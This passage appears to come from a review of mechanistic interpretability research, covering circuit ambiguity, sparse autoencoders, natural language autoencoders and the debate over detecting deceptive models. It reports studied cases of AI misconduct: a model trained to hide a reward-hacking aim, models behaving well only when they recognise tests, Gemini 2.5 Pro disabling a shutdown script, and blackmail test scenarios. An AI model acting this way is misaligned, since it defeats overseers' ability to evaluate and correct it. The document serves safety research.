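Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learned different features. Repeating an analysis with new samples and new random starting points is an easy way to find such inconsistencies. But a consistent result may still be wrong, because a biased method can make the same mistake every time.

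### Several explanations that fit

More data does not help us choose between two explanations that make the same predictions in every test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two nodes, A and B. It outputs 1 if either node is 1.

Researchers test each possible circuit by setting the nodes outside it to zero. If nodes A and B are copies of each other and either is enough to produce the right output, then A alone, B alone and the two together all pass. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, since A alone and B alone are equally small and each leaves out half the mechanism. With ten copies instead of two, 1,023 circuits would pass, and the ten smallest would each contain a single node.

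A different intervention distinguishes them. If researchers set A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the complete circuit. It is obvious which intervention to try in this network, but in a large one nobody knows this in advance, because backup routes may operate only in some contexts.

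Researchers may agree on a circuit but disagree about the algorithm it implements. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One hidden node computes "at least one" and the other computes "both". The output step could be "the first node but not the second" or "exactly one of the two nodes". These differ only when the first node is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens, because whenever both inputs are 1, at least one is.

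In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively for alternative explanations of the same behaviour. They looked for algorithms that a given circuit could implement, and for parts of the network that matched a given algorithm. Both searches produced many incompatible explanations that passed the usual tests, and many remained after the team required circuits to be as small as possible. Random networks also had multiple explanations. Large models have far more components to combine, so there is little reason to expect the first circuit found in one to be the only candidate.

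### Maps that can find anything

Distributed alignment search finds only directions and subspaces, so researchers may need more complicated maps if some features are not linear. But in 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. A perfect score with such a map is therefore not evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

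If a layer's activations are different for every input, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from its activation and then calculate any variable the researcher has proposed. To simulate a change in that variable, the map replaces the activation with one that makes the network produce the desired output. This works even if the network never calculated the variable, because the map calculates it instead. Sutter and colleagues obtained such alignments in practice for language models with random weights.

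One reply is to restrict the maps. A rotation can't do much computing itself, so a good score is more likely to reflect the network. In the competition, the simpler of the two nonlinear entries did about as well as the more flexible one on most variables, so the extra freedom may not be necessary. But any restriction assumes something about how networks represent things. A test that allows only linear maps will miss variables that the network represents nonlinearly, but removing the restriction altogether will lead it to find variables that are not there.

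Another reply is to require correct predictions on new inputs. *MIB*'s hidden test set for the indirect-object task contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data, so an alignment that has only memorised its training examples should fail. This check is useful, and structure found in random networks often fails it. But it does not fully answer Sutter and colleagues, because a map that has learned to calculate the variable may also do so correctly for new inputs.

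A third reply is that a network can have several valid descriptions, as the Clock and Pizza accounts of addition suggest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view and judges an explanation by how well it answers a stated set of questions about the network. If several explanations answer them equally well, researchers should report all of them. That seems right for descriptions at different levels of detail, but it is less satisfactory when descriptions disagree about what the network would do in an untested situation, since at most one can be correct.

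### A pathway that the network never uses

Linear maps can mislead as well. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described an *interpretability illusion* in which patching along a direction changes the output as predicted, even though the network does not use that direction to represent the variable.

Suppose a network has to report a variable c, which is either −1 or 1. Three of its neurons have these properties:

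- h₁ equals c, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- h₂ is 0 on every real input, but would affect the output if it changed.
- h₃ equals c and carries it to the output.

The output is 2h₂ + h₃. Patching h₁ alone has no effect because the output does not depend on it, and patching h₂ alone has no effect because its value is always the same. The direction halfway between them is u = (1, 1)/√2. The base input has (h₁, h₂) = (−1, 0) and the source input has (1, 0). Their values along u are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so patching along u adds √2 u, or (1, 1), and the new values are (0, 1). The output changes from −1 to 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same result as patching the variable itself.

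The patch used information in h₁ that the network ignores to switch on h₂, which is normally dormant. It left h₃, the real pathway, unchanged. Distributed alignment search can easily select a direction that works this way.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the structure such patches reveal is real. The weights from h₂ to the output exist, and the intervention correctly shows what they would do. The dispute is therefore mostly about what researchers want to explain. A dormant pathway may be as useful as an active one for controlling a model, but the patch gives the wrong location to someone who wants to know how the model normally produces its answer.

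Researchers can check for the illusion by splitting the direction into the part that later layers read and the part they don't. In the example, later layers read only h₂, and patching it alone has no effect. Researchers can also compare the patched activations with those on real inputs. A value of 1 for a neuron that is otherwise always 0 is a clear warning, though in a large model the difference may be spread thinly over thousands of neurons.

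### What a claim should report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes reporting standards for claims about mechanisms, and exempts exploratory work that only aims to generate hypotheses. Together with the other tests, its proposals suggest that a well-supported claim should report:

- the behaviour and the range of inputs it covers, and whether it concerns information that is present, information that has an effect, or the mechanism the model normally uses;
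- how much of the behaviour the explanation leaves out, including the model's mistakes, and which type of ablation the researchers used;
- how well the same method scores on a suitable null model;
- how much the result changes with new samples, random starting points and reasonable changes of settings;
- which rival explanations the researchers tested, which interventions ruled them out, and which ones remain;
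- whether the explanation predicted results on new inputs, and whether the interventions kept activations within their normal range.

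## Evidence from practical use

Researchers can also judge an interpretability method by whether it helps with a task outside interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. This test doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of what a good explanation looks like, but its result depends on which other methods are compared, because a simpler one may do the task as well or better.

### Detecting harmful intent

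In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the results of such a test for SAEs. They argued that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to be aligned.

The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples, including harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Some harmful requests included *jailbreaks*, texts that people add to get round a model's refusals. Other prompts contained harmful text but were innocent, because the user only wanted a word count. The team then tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

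A linear probe uses every activation in a layer, while a sparse SAE probe uses only one or a few SAE features. The team expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

In Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe generalised better than the probes built on SAE features. It had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. No single SAE feature fitted even the training data well. Probes that used about 20 SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

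The SAEs had also lost some of the relevant information. On unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations. On familiar prompts, the difference was only 0.002.

Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the failure was due to the SAEs. The SAEs may have missed concepts that the model uses. But "harmful intent" may also be a category that people impose, with no short description in terms of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly on this test.

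SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. While looking for features that separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a detector could have scored well without recognising harm. The team removed such differences from the data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

However, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar dataset flaws without using SAEs. They also found that adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods did not consistently beat the standard methods alone. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say they "really wanted SAEs to win", but report that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

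Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably over-invested in them. Their team made basic SAE research a lower priority but kept using SAEs to explore data and puzzling behaviour. They said their own result would not have been enough to change course, and that similar failures elsewhere had also influenced them.

Neither kind of probe requires knowing how the model recognises harm, or even whether it uses the information the probe reads. Monitoring may not need that knowledge. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, by early 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both deployed systems in which an activation probe that needs little compute screens for jailbreaks before a more compute-intensive language-model classifier.

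### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of controlling a model, using 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models. Each method had to detect a concept in text and make the model include it in answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

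| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
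| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but among the worst methods for steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples made them much better at detection but no better at steering. A direction that carries information about a concept therefore does not necessarily make the model talk about that concept. Even the improved SAE detector barely beat the score of 0.914 achieved by a classifier that only counted words.

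The comparison was not entirely fair to SAEs. The other trained methods learned each concept from up to 144 labelled examples, whereas the basic SAE method relied on labels that an automatic system had written for its features. If a feature for bridges has the label "San Francisco", it will fail a test on San Francisco even if it steers perfectly towards bridges. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels at least partly explained the low scores.

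In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore replaced the labels. They matched SAE features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum, leaving out features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output. With these labels, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to LoRA's score from *AxBench* but was still worse than prompting.

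In one example, a feature for alcohol was active while the model translated "good evening" into French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, and the response received an overall score of 1.5. The judge was less reliable in another case. Steered with a feature for ornithology, the model described Walt Disney as a bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge scored this zero for ornithology, which made the overall score zero.

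The new labels clearly helped, and features that Jørgensen and Hansen chose only by matching them to tags steered almost as well as those they also screened for an effect on the output. This is good evidence that the earlier labels understated what SAE features can do. It does not show that SAEs match LoRA in general, because the LoRA score came from the original concepts. Prompting improved with the new, simpler concepts, so LoRA might have improved too. Because the method keeps only the best matches, it also can't steer towards every concept a user might choose. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried it on Llama-3.1-8B, they could not steer the model well.

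Steering tests a feature's label more directly than detection does, because it checks whether the feature has the effect the label suggests. But steering requires knowing only what the feature does to the output, not which circuit activates it.

### Translating activations into text

Labelled examples are of little use to someone who does not know what to look for. An investigator might know only that a model has behaved oddly. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, are meant for this situation. An NLA consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The *verbaliser* V turns an activation h into a passage of text, and the *reconstructor* R tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the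 average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write passages that lead to good reconstructions. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the remaining squared error averages 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70 per cent, of the variance. The team's NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent.

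This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could end up using a private code. To discourage this, the team first trained them on Claude's summaries of the text that produced each activation. In some early runs without this step, the generated text became garbled while reconstruction improved. In the finished NLAs, paraphrasing the generated text or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

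On five tests with known answers, NLA text became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On one classification test for Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose only from 83 to 86 per cent. The tests do not show an advantage over simpler methods, since a language model that read the original prompt would probably do well on all of them.

NLAs also produce false claims. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one passage included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several tokens. However, the researchers could check only claims about the prompt, since nobody can check claims about what the model was "thinking" in the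 same way.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA text had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed the drink to champagne.

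In five such conversations, each with a different language, the NLA text mentioned that language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and it found such examples when it searched the training data. The NLA only extracted information from activations and did not show how the model guessed a user's language, but that information was enough to suggest what to search for.

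In another case, the audit also examined the mechanism. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the team had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA text suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph supported this, because features for "ends with 91", computed while the model read the question, outweighed those for the tool's answer. The NLA text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team thought the model had noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive.

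The team also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, one NLA passage read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16 per cent of tests for destructive coding, 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark and less than 1 per cent of real conversations.

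These percentages do not measure how often the model believed it was in a test. The team read NLA text at 50 random tokens per response and counted the response if the text at any of them suggested awareness. If the text wrongly suggested awareness at one token in 1,000, about 5 per cent of responses would be counted by mistake. But 50 tokens can easily miss a brief suspicion in a long response, and in the blackmail scenario the NLA text suggested awareness in fewer responses than the model's own words did.

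The changes between conditions are more convincing. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the NLA measure in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a linear probe might detect the same thing. NLAs also need a lot of compute because they generate hundreds of tokens for each activation. In May 2026, Anthropic considered them impractical for reading every token of a long conversation.

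### Finding a planted aim

For a harder test, the team used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden aim. The model had read invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, the automatic graders used to train chatbots. The study supposedly listed 52 biases that all these graders share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so.

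An AI agent investigated the model and won if it discovered the shared cause of the odd behaviour. In earlier work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on data that included the invented documents, but not with one trained without them. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting agents search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an NLA and an SAE on ordinary text. Agents without access to the model's training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the NLA and less than 3 per cent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the bias that connected them.

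This is a real advantage over the alternatives tested, although the agents still failed in most attempts. When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, a simple search often found the invented documents almost at once, and the NLA gave no added benefit. The team had also adjusted the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which may have favoured the NLA. Outside researchers can try similar audits on an open-source copy of the model, announced on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

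Success did not require identifying a circuit that connects the hidden aim to the behaviour. It may not have required accurate readings of the activations either. The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. It might have detected only a recipe with chocolate in the activations and generated the rest from that stored information. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. This suggests that the activations affect the explanations, but the weights may still have supplied some of the content.

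### Useful tools and true explanations

A tool can be useful even if the explanation that comes with it is false. An auditor can use a clue from either the activation or the verbaliser's memory, as long as it leads to the hidden aim, but someone who wants to know what the activation represents needs to know which of the two it came from. Similarly, the question-mark feature could have helped to sort harmful from harmless prompts in the original data even though it was not a feature for harm.

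A true explanation may also have no immediate use. The account of how a small transformer adds numbers by rotation is among the best supported in the field, but addition doesn't require a transformer. The account was valuable because it helped explain why the network seemed to learn so suddenly.

Practical success is stronger evidence for an explanation when a wrong explanation would probably have failed. The linear probe's near-perfect score is consistent with many accounts of how the model recognises harm. By contrast, the NLA text about Russian led to a specific guess about faulty training data, which could easily have been wrong. Even so, a published success cannot show how often similar text misleads investigators.

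## Whether complete reverse-engineering is reachable and worth pursuing

Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data without finding out how the model guessed a user's language. Most practical successes have likewise needed only a partial explanation. But according to Shallow Review, supporters of complete reverse-engineering hope to predict how a model will act in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. Critics doubt that complete reverse-engineering is possible, and some doubt that it would be worth the effort even if it were.

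### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly and nonlinearly. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up each neuron's contribution.

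Their best argument concerns size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can hold in mind may have to fit in a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a billionfold reduction. If a description that short captured what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary of only the main patterns would leave out the rare cases that no simple rule handles, which are often the dangerous ones.

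The network that learned modular addition uses 512 neurons to compute what one line of code can, so a large network can in principle have a short explanation. But a language model also stores an enormous number of facts that no rule generates, such as the capital of each country, and a complete account would have to list them.

A complete explanation could be long and still be useful. Engineers understand large programs without memorising them, because they can look up the part they need. An explanation a thousand times smaller than a terabyte of weights would be a gigabyte of text, or roughly 170 million words. Reading it once at 250 words a minute would take about 11,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work. It would therefore be useful only if readers could consult one part without knowing the rest, and self-repair suggests that the parts of a language model depend on one another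 more than the parts of a well-designed program do.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to this kind of pessimism by arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. This is a good reason to keep going, but it does not show that a complete account is possible, since biologists have learned a great deal about cells without completely explaining one.

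Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2021, for example, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent". That judgement was harsh at the time, and the later results on readable neurons and hidden aims make it harder to defend.

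Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, which reads and changes patterns of activity spread across many neurons. They expect the overall organisation to matter more than any single component, because models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. This approach may well be the better way to control a model. But changing these patterns to make a model more honest does not explain how the model decides what to say, so representation engineering has a different goal from reverse-engineering.

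### What complexity theory rules out

Even a precisely defined part of the task can be too hard for any fast algorithm to guarantee a solution. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved this for many versions of the search for circuits. They studied networks made only of MLP layers and treated each neuron as a separate unit. In one version, a researcher has a network M, an input x and a limit u, and has to find a circuit C such that

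C(x) = M(x) and |C| ≤ u

In other words, at most u neurons must give the network's output on their own. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, because you only have to run it. Finding one may take much longer, because 100 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible subsets. The problem is *NP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time that grows only as a power of its size, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

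The search is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because checking a single candidate may require trying them all. A network with 50 on/off input units has about 10¹⁵ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits can pass tests on one dataset and fail elsewhere.

In general, the problem stays hard even for shallow networks. No fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size, even if it is allowed to fail occasionally. Finding a small set of neurons to ablate or patch is hard in similar ways.

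Some less demanding questions have fast answers. For example, a researcher can quickly find a working circuit containing a neuron whose removal breaks it. One way is to list the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one by one. The output is right at the start and wrong by the end, so some single removal must break it. Testing the network with half the neurons removed shows which half of the list contains such a removal, and repeated halving finds it in about ten runs for 1,000 neurons.

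The resulting circuit may still include hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues call it *quasi-minimal*. They suggest that ACDC, the algorithm that deletes connections whose removal has little effect, is good at finding these circuits but unlikely to find the smallest ones.

### From the worst case to a trained network

If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most theorists believe, these theorems rule out a fast method that finds the smallest circuit in every network. They do not show that the search is hard in GPT-2 or Claude. Proofs of such theorems usually construct networks that encode puzzles known to be hard, and training on text may never produce similar networks.

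Training is an encouraging precedent, because finding the best possible weights for a network is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet ordinary training finds good ones. Similarly, software for *satisfiability*, an NP-complete problem in logic, solves many large practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some circuit searches into satisfiability problems and use the same software.

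Training, however, can stop at any good set of weights, whereas someone who wants to rule out a harmful mechanism cannot settle for a circuit that is right on most inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks lack a structure that makes the search easy, because existing methods often find unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. Poor methods could also explain those failures. Researchers can also change the network's structure, as OpenAI did with weight-sparse transformers.

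The theorems also do not cover the whole task. Even with a fast way to identify the smallest circuit for every behaviour, people would still have to work out what the circuits compute.

### Leaving the work to AI

AI agents already write descriptions of neurons, and larger numbers of them could do most of the work. Adding agents would not be enough in the worst case, where a search has to try every subset of neurons, because doubling the number of agents makes room for only one more neuron in the same time. But the work of labelling a network's parts grows roughly in proportion to their number, and agents might discover regularities that make an exhaustive search unnecessary.

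In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda predicted that human researchers would never make interpretability truly reliable, but did not feel able to forecast the effect of AI systems doing the research, or "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center". Such systems might inspect every feature in a dictionary, though Nanda guessed that other ways of using AI to supervise AI should come first.

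People would still need a way to check the agents' work. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, warns that a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what is happening inside it. Spot checks help with honest mistakes but not with rare or deliberate ones. If agents label a million components and people find no errors in a random sample of 1,000, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the labels are wrong, which still allows for 3,000 errors. If a dishonest agent had falsified only ten labels, the sample would have a 1 per cent chance of including any of them.

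A better check is to replace the model's activations with the ones the explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. Researchers can run this test without understanding the whole explanation, but it covers only the inputs they try.

People may be unable to grasp a complete explanation of a model. In a comment on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the full goal, a reader argued that AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and that no person can hold it all. Looking up the relevant part for each question does not fully solve this, because something elsewhere in the model might invalidate the answer. Ruling that out requires relying on an account of the rest of the model. People often rely on engineers and software in this way, but here the engineering might be done by the kind of AI system they want to check.

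### Looking for deception

Much of the argument about usefulness concerns models that might deceive their developers. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) reviewed a list of ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI and found most of them weak. Segerie argued that other methods would usually work better, especially against a model that behaves well in training while hiding a different aim. Segerie deliberately overstated some claims so that readers would dispute particular points.

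Some of those claims have held up well. Simple probes and prompts beat sparse autoencoders at several tasks. The more sweeping version has not held up, since natural language autoencoders helped AI agents find a planted goal when other tools mostly failed.

The usual case for interpretability is that a deceptive model can easily say what its developers want to hear, but faking its internal computations would be much harder. Nanda once thought this made interpretability a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* withdraws that claim, arguing that its supporters hold behavioural tests to a standard of rigour that interpretability can't meet either. Superposition and the errors of existing tools already prevent confident conclusions, even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. Nanda loosely defines high reliability as perhaps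 a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and does not expect any current approach to achieve it against an AI far more intelligent than people.

The hardest part is proving that something is absent. Nanda asks whether a researcher would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model to rule out a deceptive circuit. No such percentage is enough by itself, because it doesn't measure whether the unexplained part contains anything dangerous. An explanation that predicts the model's output on 99.99 per cent of prompts is still wrong on 100 in every million, and a routine that responds to one rare phrase could cause any of those errors. The routine might also occupy a tiny share of the weights and have almost no effect on average loss.

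A reader of the essay suggested running only the 99.9 per cent of a model that researchers understand. The idea is attractive because it would remove a deceptive circuit without anyone having to find it. Another participant replied that the supposedly understood part could still carry hidden information, for example in the exact strengths of features or in features whose labels are slightly wrong. Rules that make sense individually might also combine in unexpected ways. For now the proposal is mostly hypothetical, since Anthropic's replacement models still often predict a different next token from the originals.

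Nanda concluded that developers should combine many imperfect safeguards, with interpretability as one of them. Other safeguards include checking whether several copies of a model give inconsistent answers, and editing a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it is not being tested. Adding a method helps more when it catches models that the others miss. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20 per cent of deceptive models and an internal monitor misses 30 per cent. Together they miss 6 per cent if their failures are independent, but still 20 per cent if the monitor misses every model that the test misses.

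Potts rejects most sceptical views of interpretability but takes seriously the doubts about whether it helps with safety. Potts lists clear successes in improving AI systems, such as better designs for state space models (an alternative to transformers) that came out of the discovery of induction heads. In August 2025, Potts had no such success story for safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed this from its behaviour. OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the instructions it gave the model, and as far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part in finding or fixing the problem.

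Potts thinks someone whose livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks should put most of their immediate effort into large-scale adversarial testing. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests will eventually start to fail.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Soon afterwards, Anthropic's existing behavioural tests detected no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector that represented being tested, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) offered this use of steering as an example of what the field should do, and announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering.

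The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda said in a talk that the years of ambitious work had been basically useless for this problem. The case is a success for work with a model's internals, and probably the kind that Potts was looking for. The 8 per cent is harder to interpret, because subtracting a vector can have side effects, and some of the misbehaviour may not be what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe distinguishing such side effects from the effect of the changed belief as a core difficulty.

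Their approach starts from a *North Star*, a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests. Researchers then choose a *proxy task* that they can attempt on current models and that gives a clear result. The proxy is good only if success would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star. The team welcomes purely exploratory work, but aims to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything a proxy task can confirm.

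They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one of their investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after a direct request to allow the shutdown, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. The model's written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction mattered more. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation without examining any activations.

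The model stopped resisting when the prompt changed, which is good evidence that it was not determined to stay running. But this method works only if the model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour, and that may become less common.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons to think complete reverse-engineering is still far off. Sparse autoencoder errors show no sign of going away, self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret, and networks designed to be readable are too expensive at the largest scale. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools. An attribution graph explains one token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens would need 10,000 graphs, and each sampled word changes what the model does next. Cammarata's and Goodfire's later work on neurons suggests that superposition is less of an obstacle in MLP layers,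 but does not remove these other problems.

Proxy tasks have risks of their own. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss any model that deceives more subtly. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, argues that understanding a model and improving a score do not coexist for long as aims, because research survives if it beats simple methods on the chosen task, whether or not it has improved anyone's understanding.

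That worry is reasonable, but a proxy task can also test understanding. Examples include finding a planted aim and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. A harder objection is that nobody can choose a good proxy for a discovery they have not yet imagined. One commenter on the DeepMind team's post argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. The team accepted that undirected research sometimes produces the most important results and wanted part of the field to continue it. But they thought researchers already did too much of it because they enjoy it, so the next person to join should probably choose something more practical.

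### Gao's case for the ambitious goal

By then Rob Wiblin had introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind weight-sparse transformers, disagreed in a personal capacity. Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing messages, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. Complete understanding would be like using a proper debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. This would matter most for questions that a model's behaviour cannot settle, such as whether it is secretly scheming.

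Gao also argues that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. A method they have only seen succeed on current models could fail without warning on very different future ones. A supporter in the comments added that training models against a warning signal also teaches them to avoid setting it off. Understanding the cause of a problem would let developers correct it at the source instead.

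Gao also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can test descriptions of features by replacing real activations with the activations they predict, and test circuits with causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao and others can think of, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares the 2022 circuit for indirect objects with circuits from weight-sparse models. The 2022 circuit has 1,664 channels, 64 in each of its 26 attention heads. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a somewhat stricter test, because OpenAI replaced everything outside the circuit with averages from all its training text, not just from similar sentences.

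The improvement is large, but the newer circuits come from models that OpenAI trained to be easy to explain. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that researchers can extend the technique to existing models. Neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao next aims to build a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers might learn enough from it to attempt GPT-2.

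The two camps disagree most clearly about what counts as progress. If an explanation's error falls from 20 to 10 per cent, Gao would see a step towards full understanding. Nanda, Engels and colleagues would ask what anyone can now do that they could not do before. Their experience with sparse autoencoders supports this standard, since they spent months improving reconstruction scores without learning whether the method was useful. But new knowledge can take longer than a few months to become useful, and Gao's plan involves years of work on models that nobody needs to make safe. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but argues that it is worth attempting because success would be very valuable.

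### Anthropic changes its priorities

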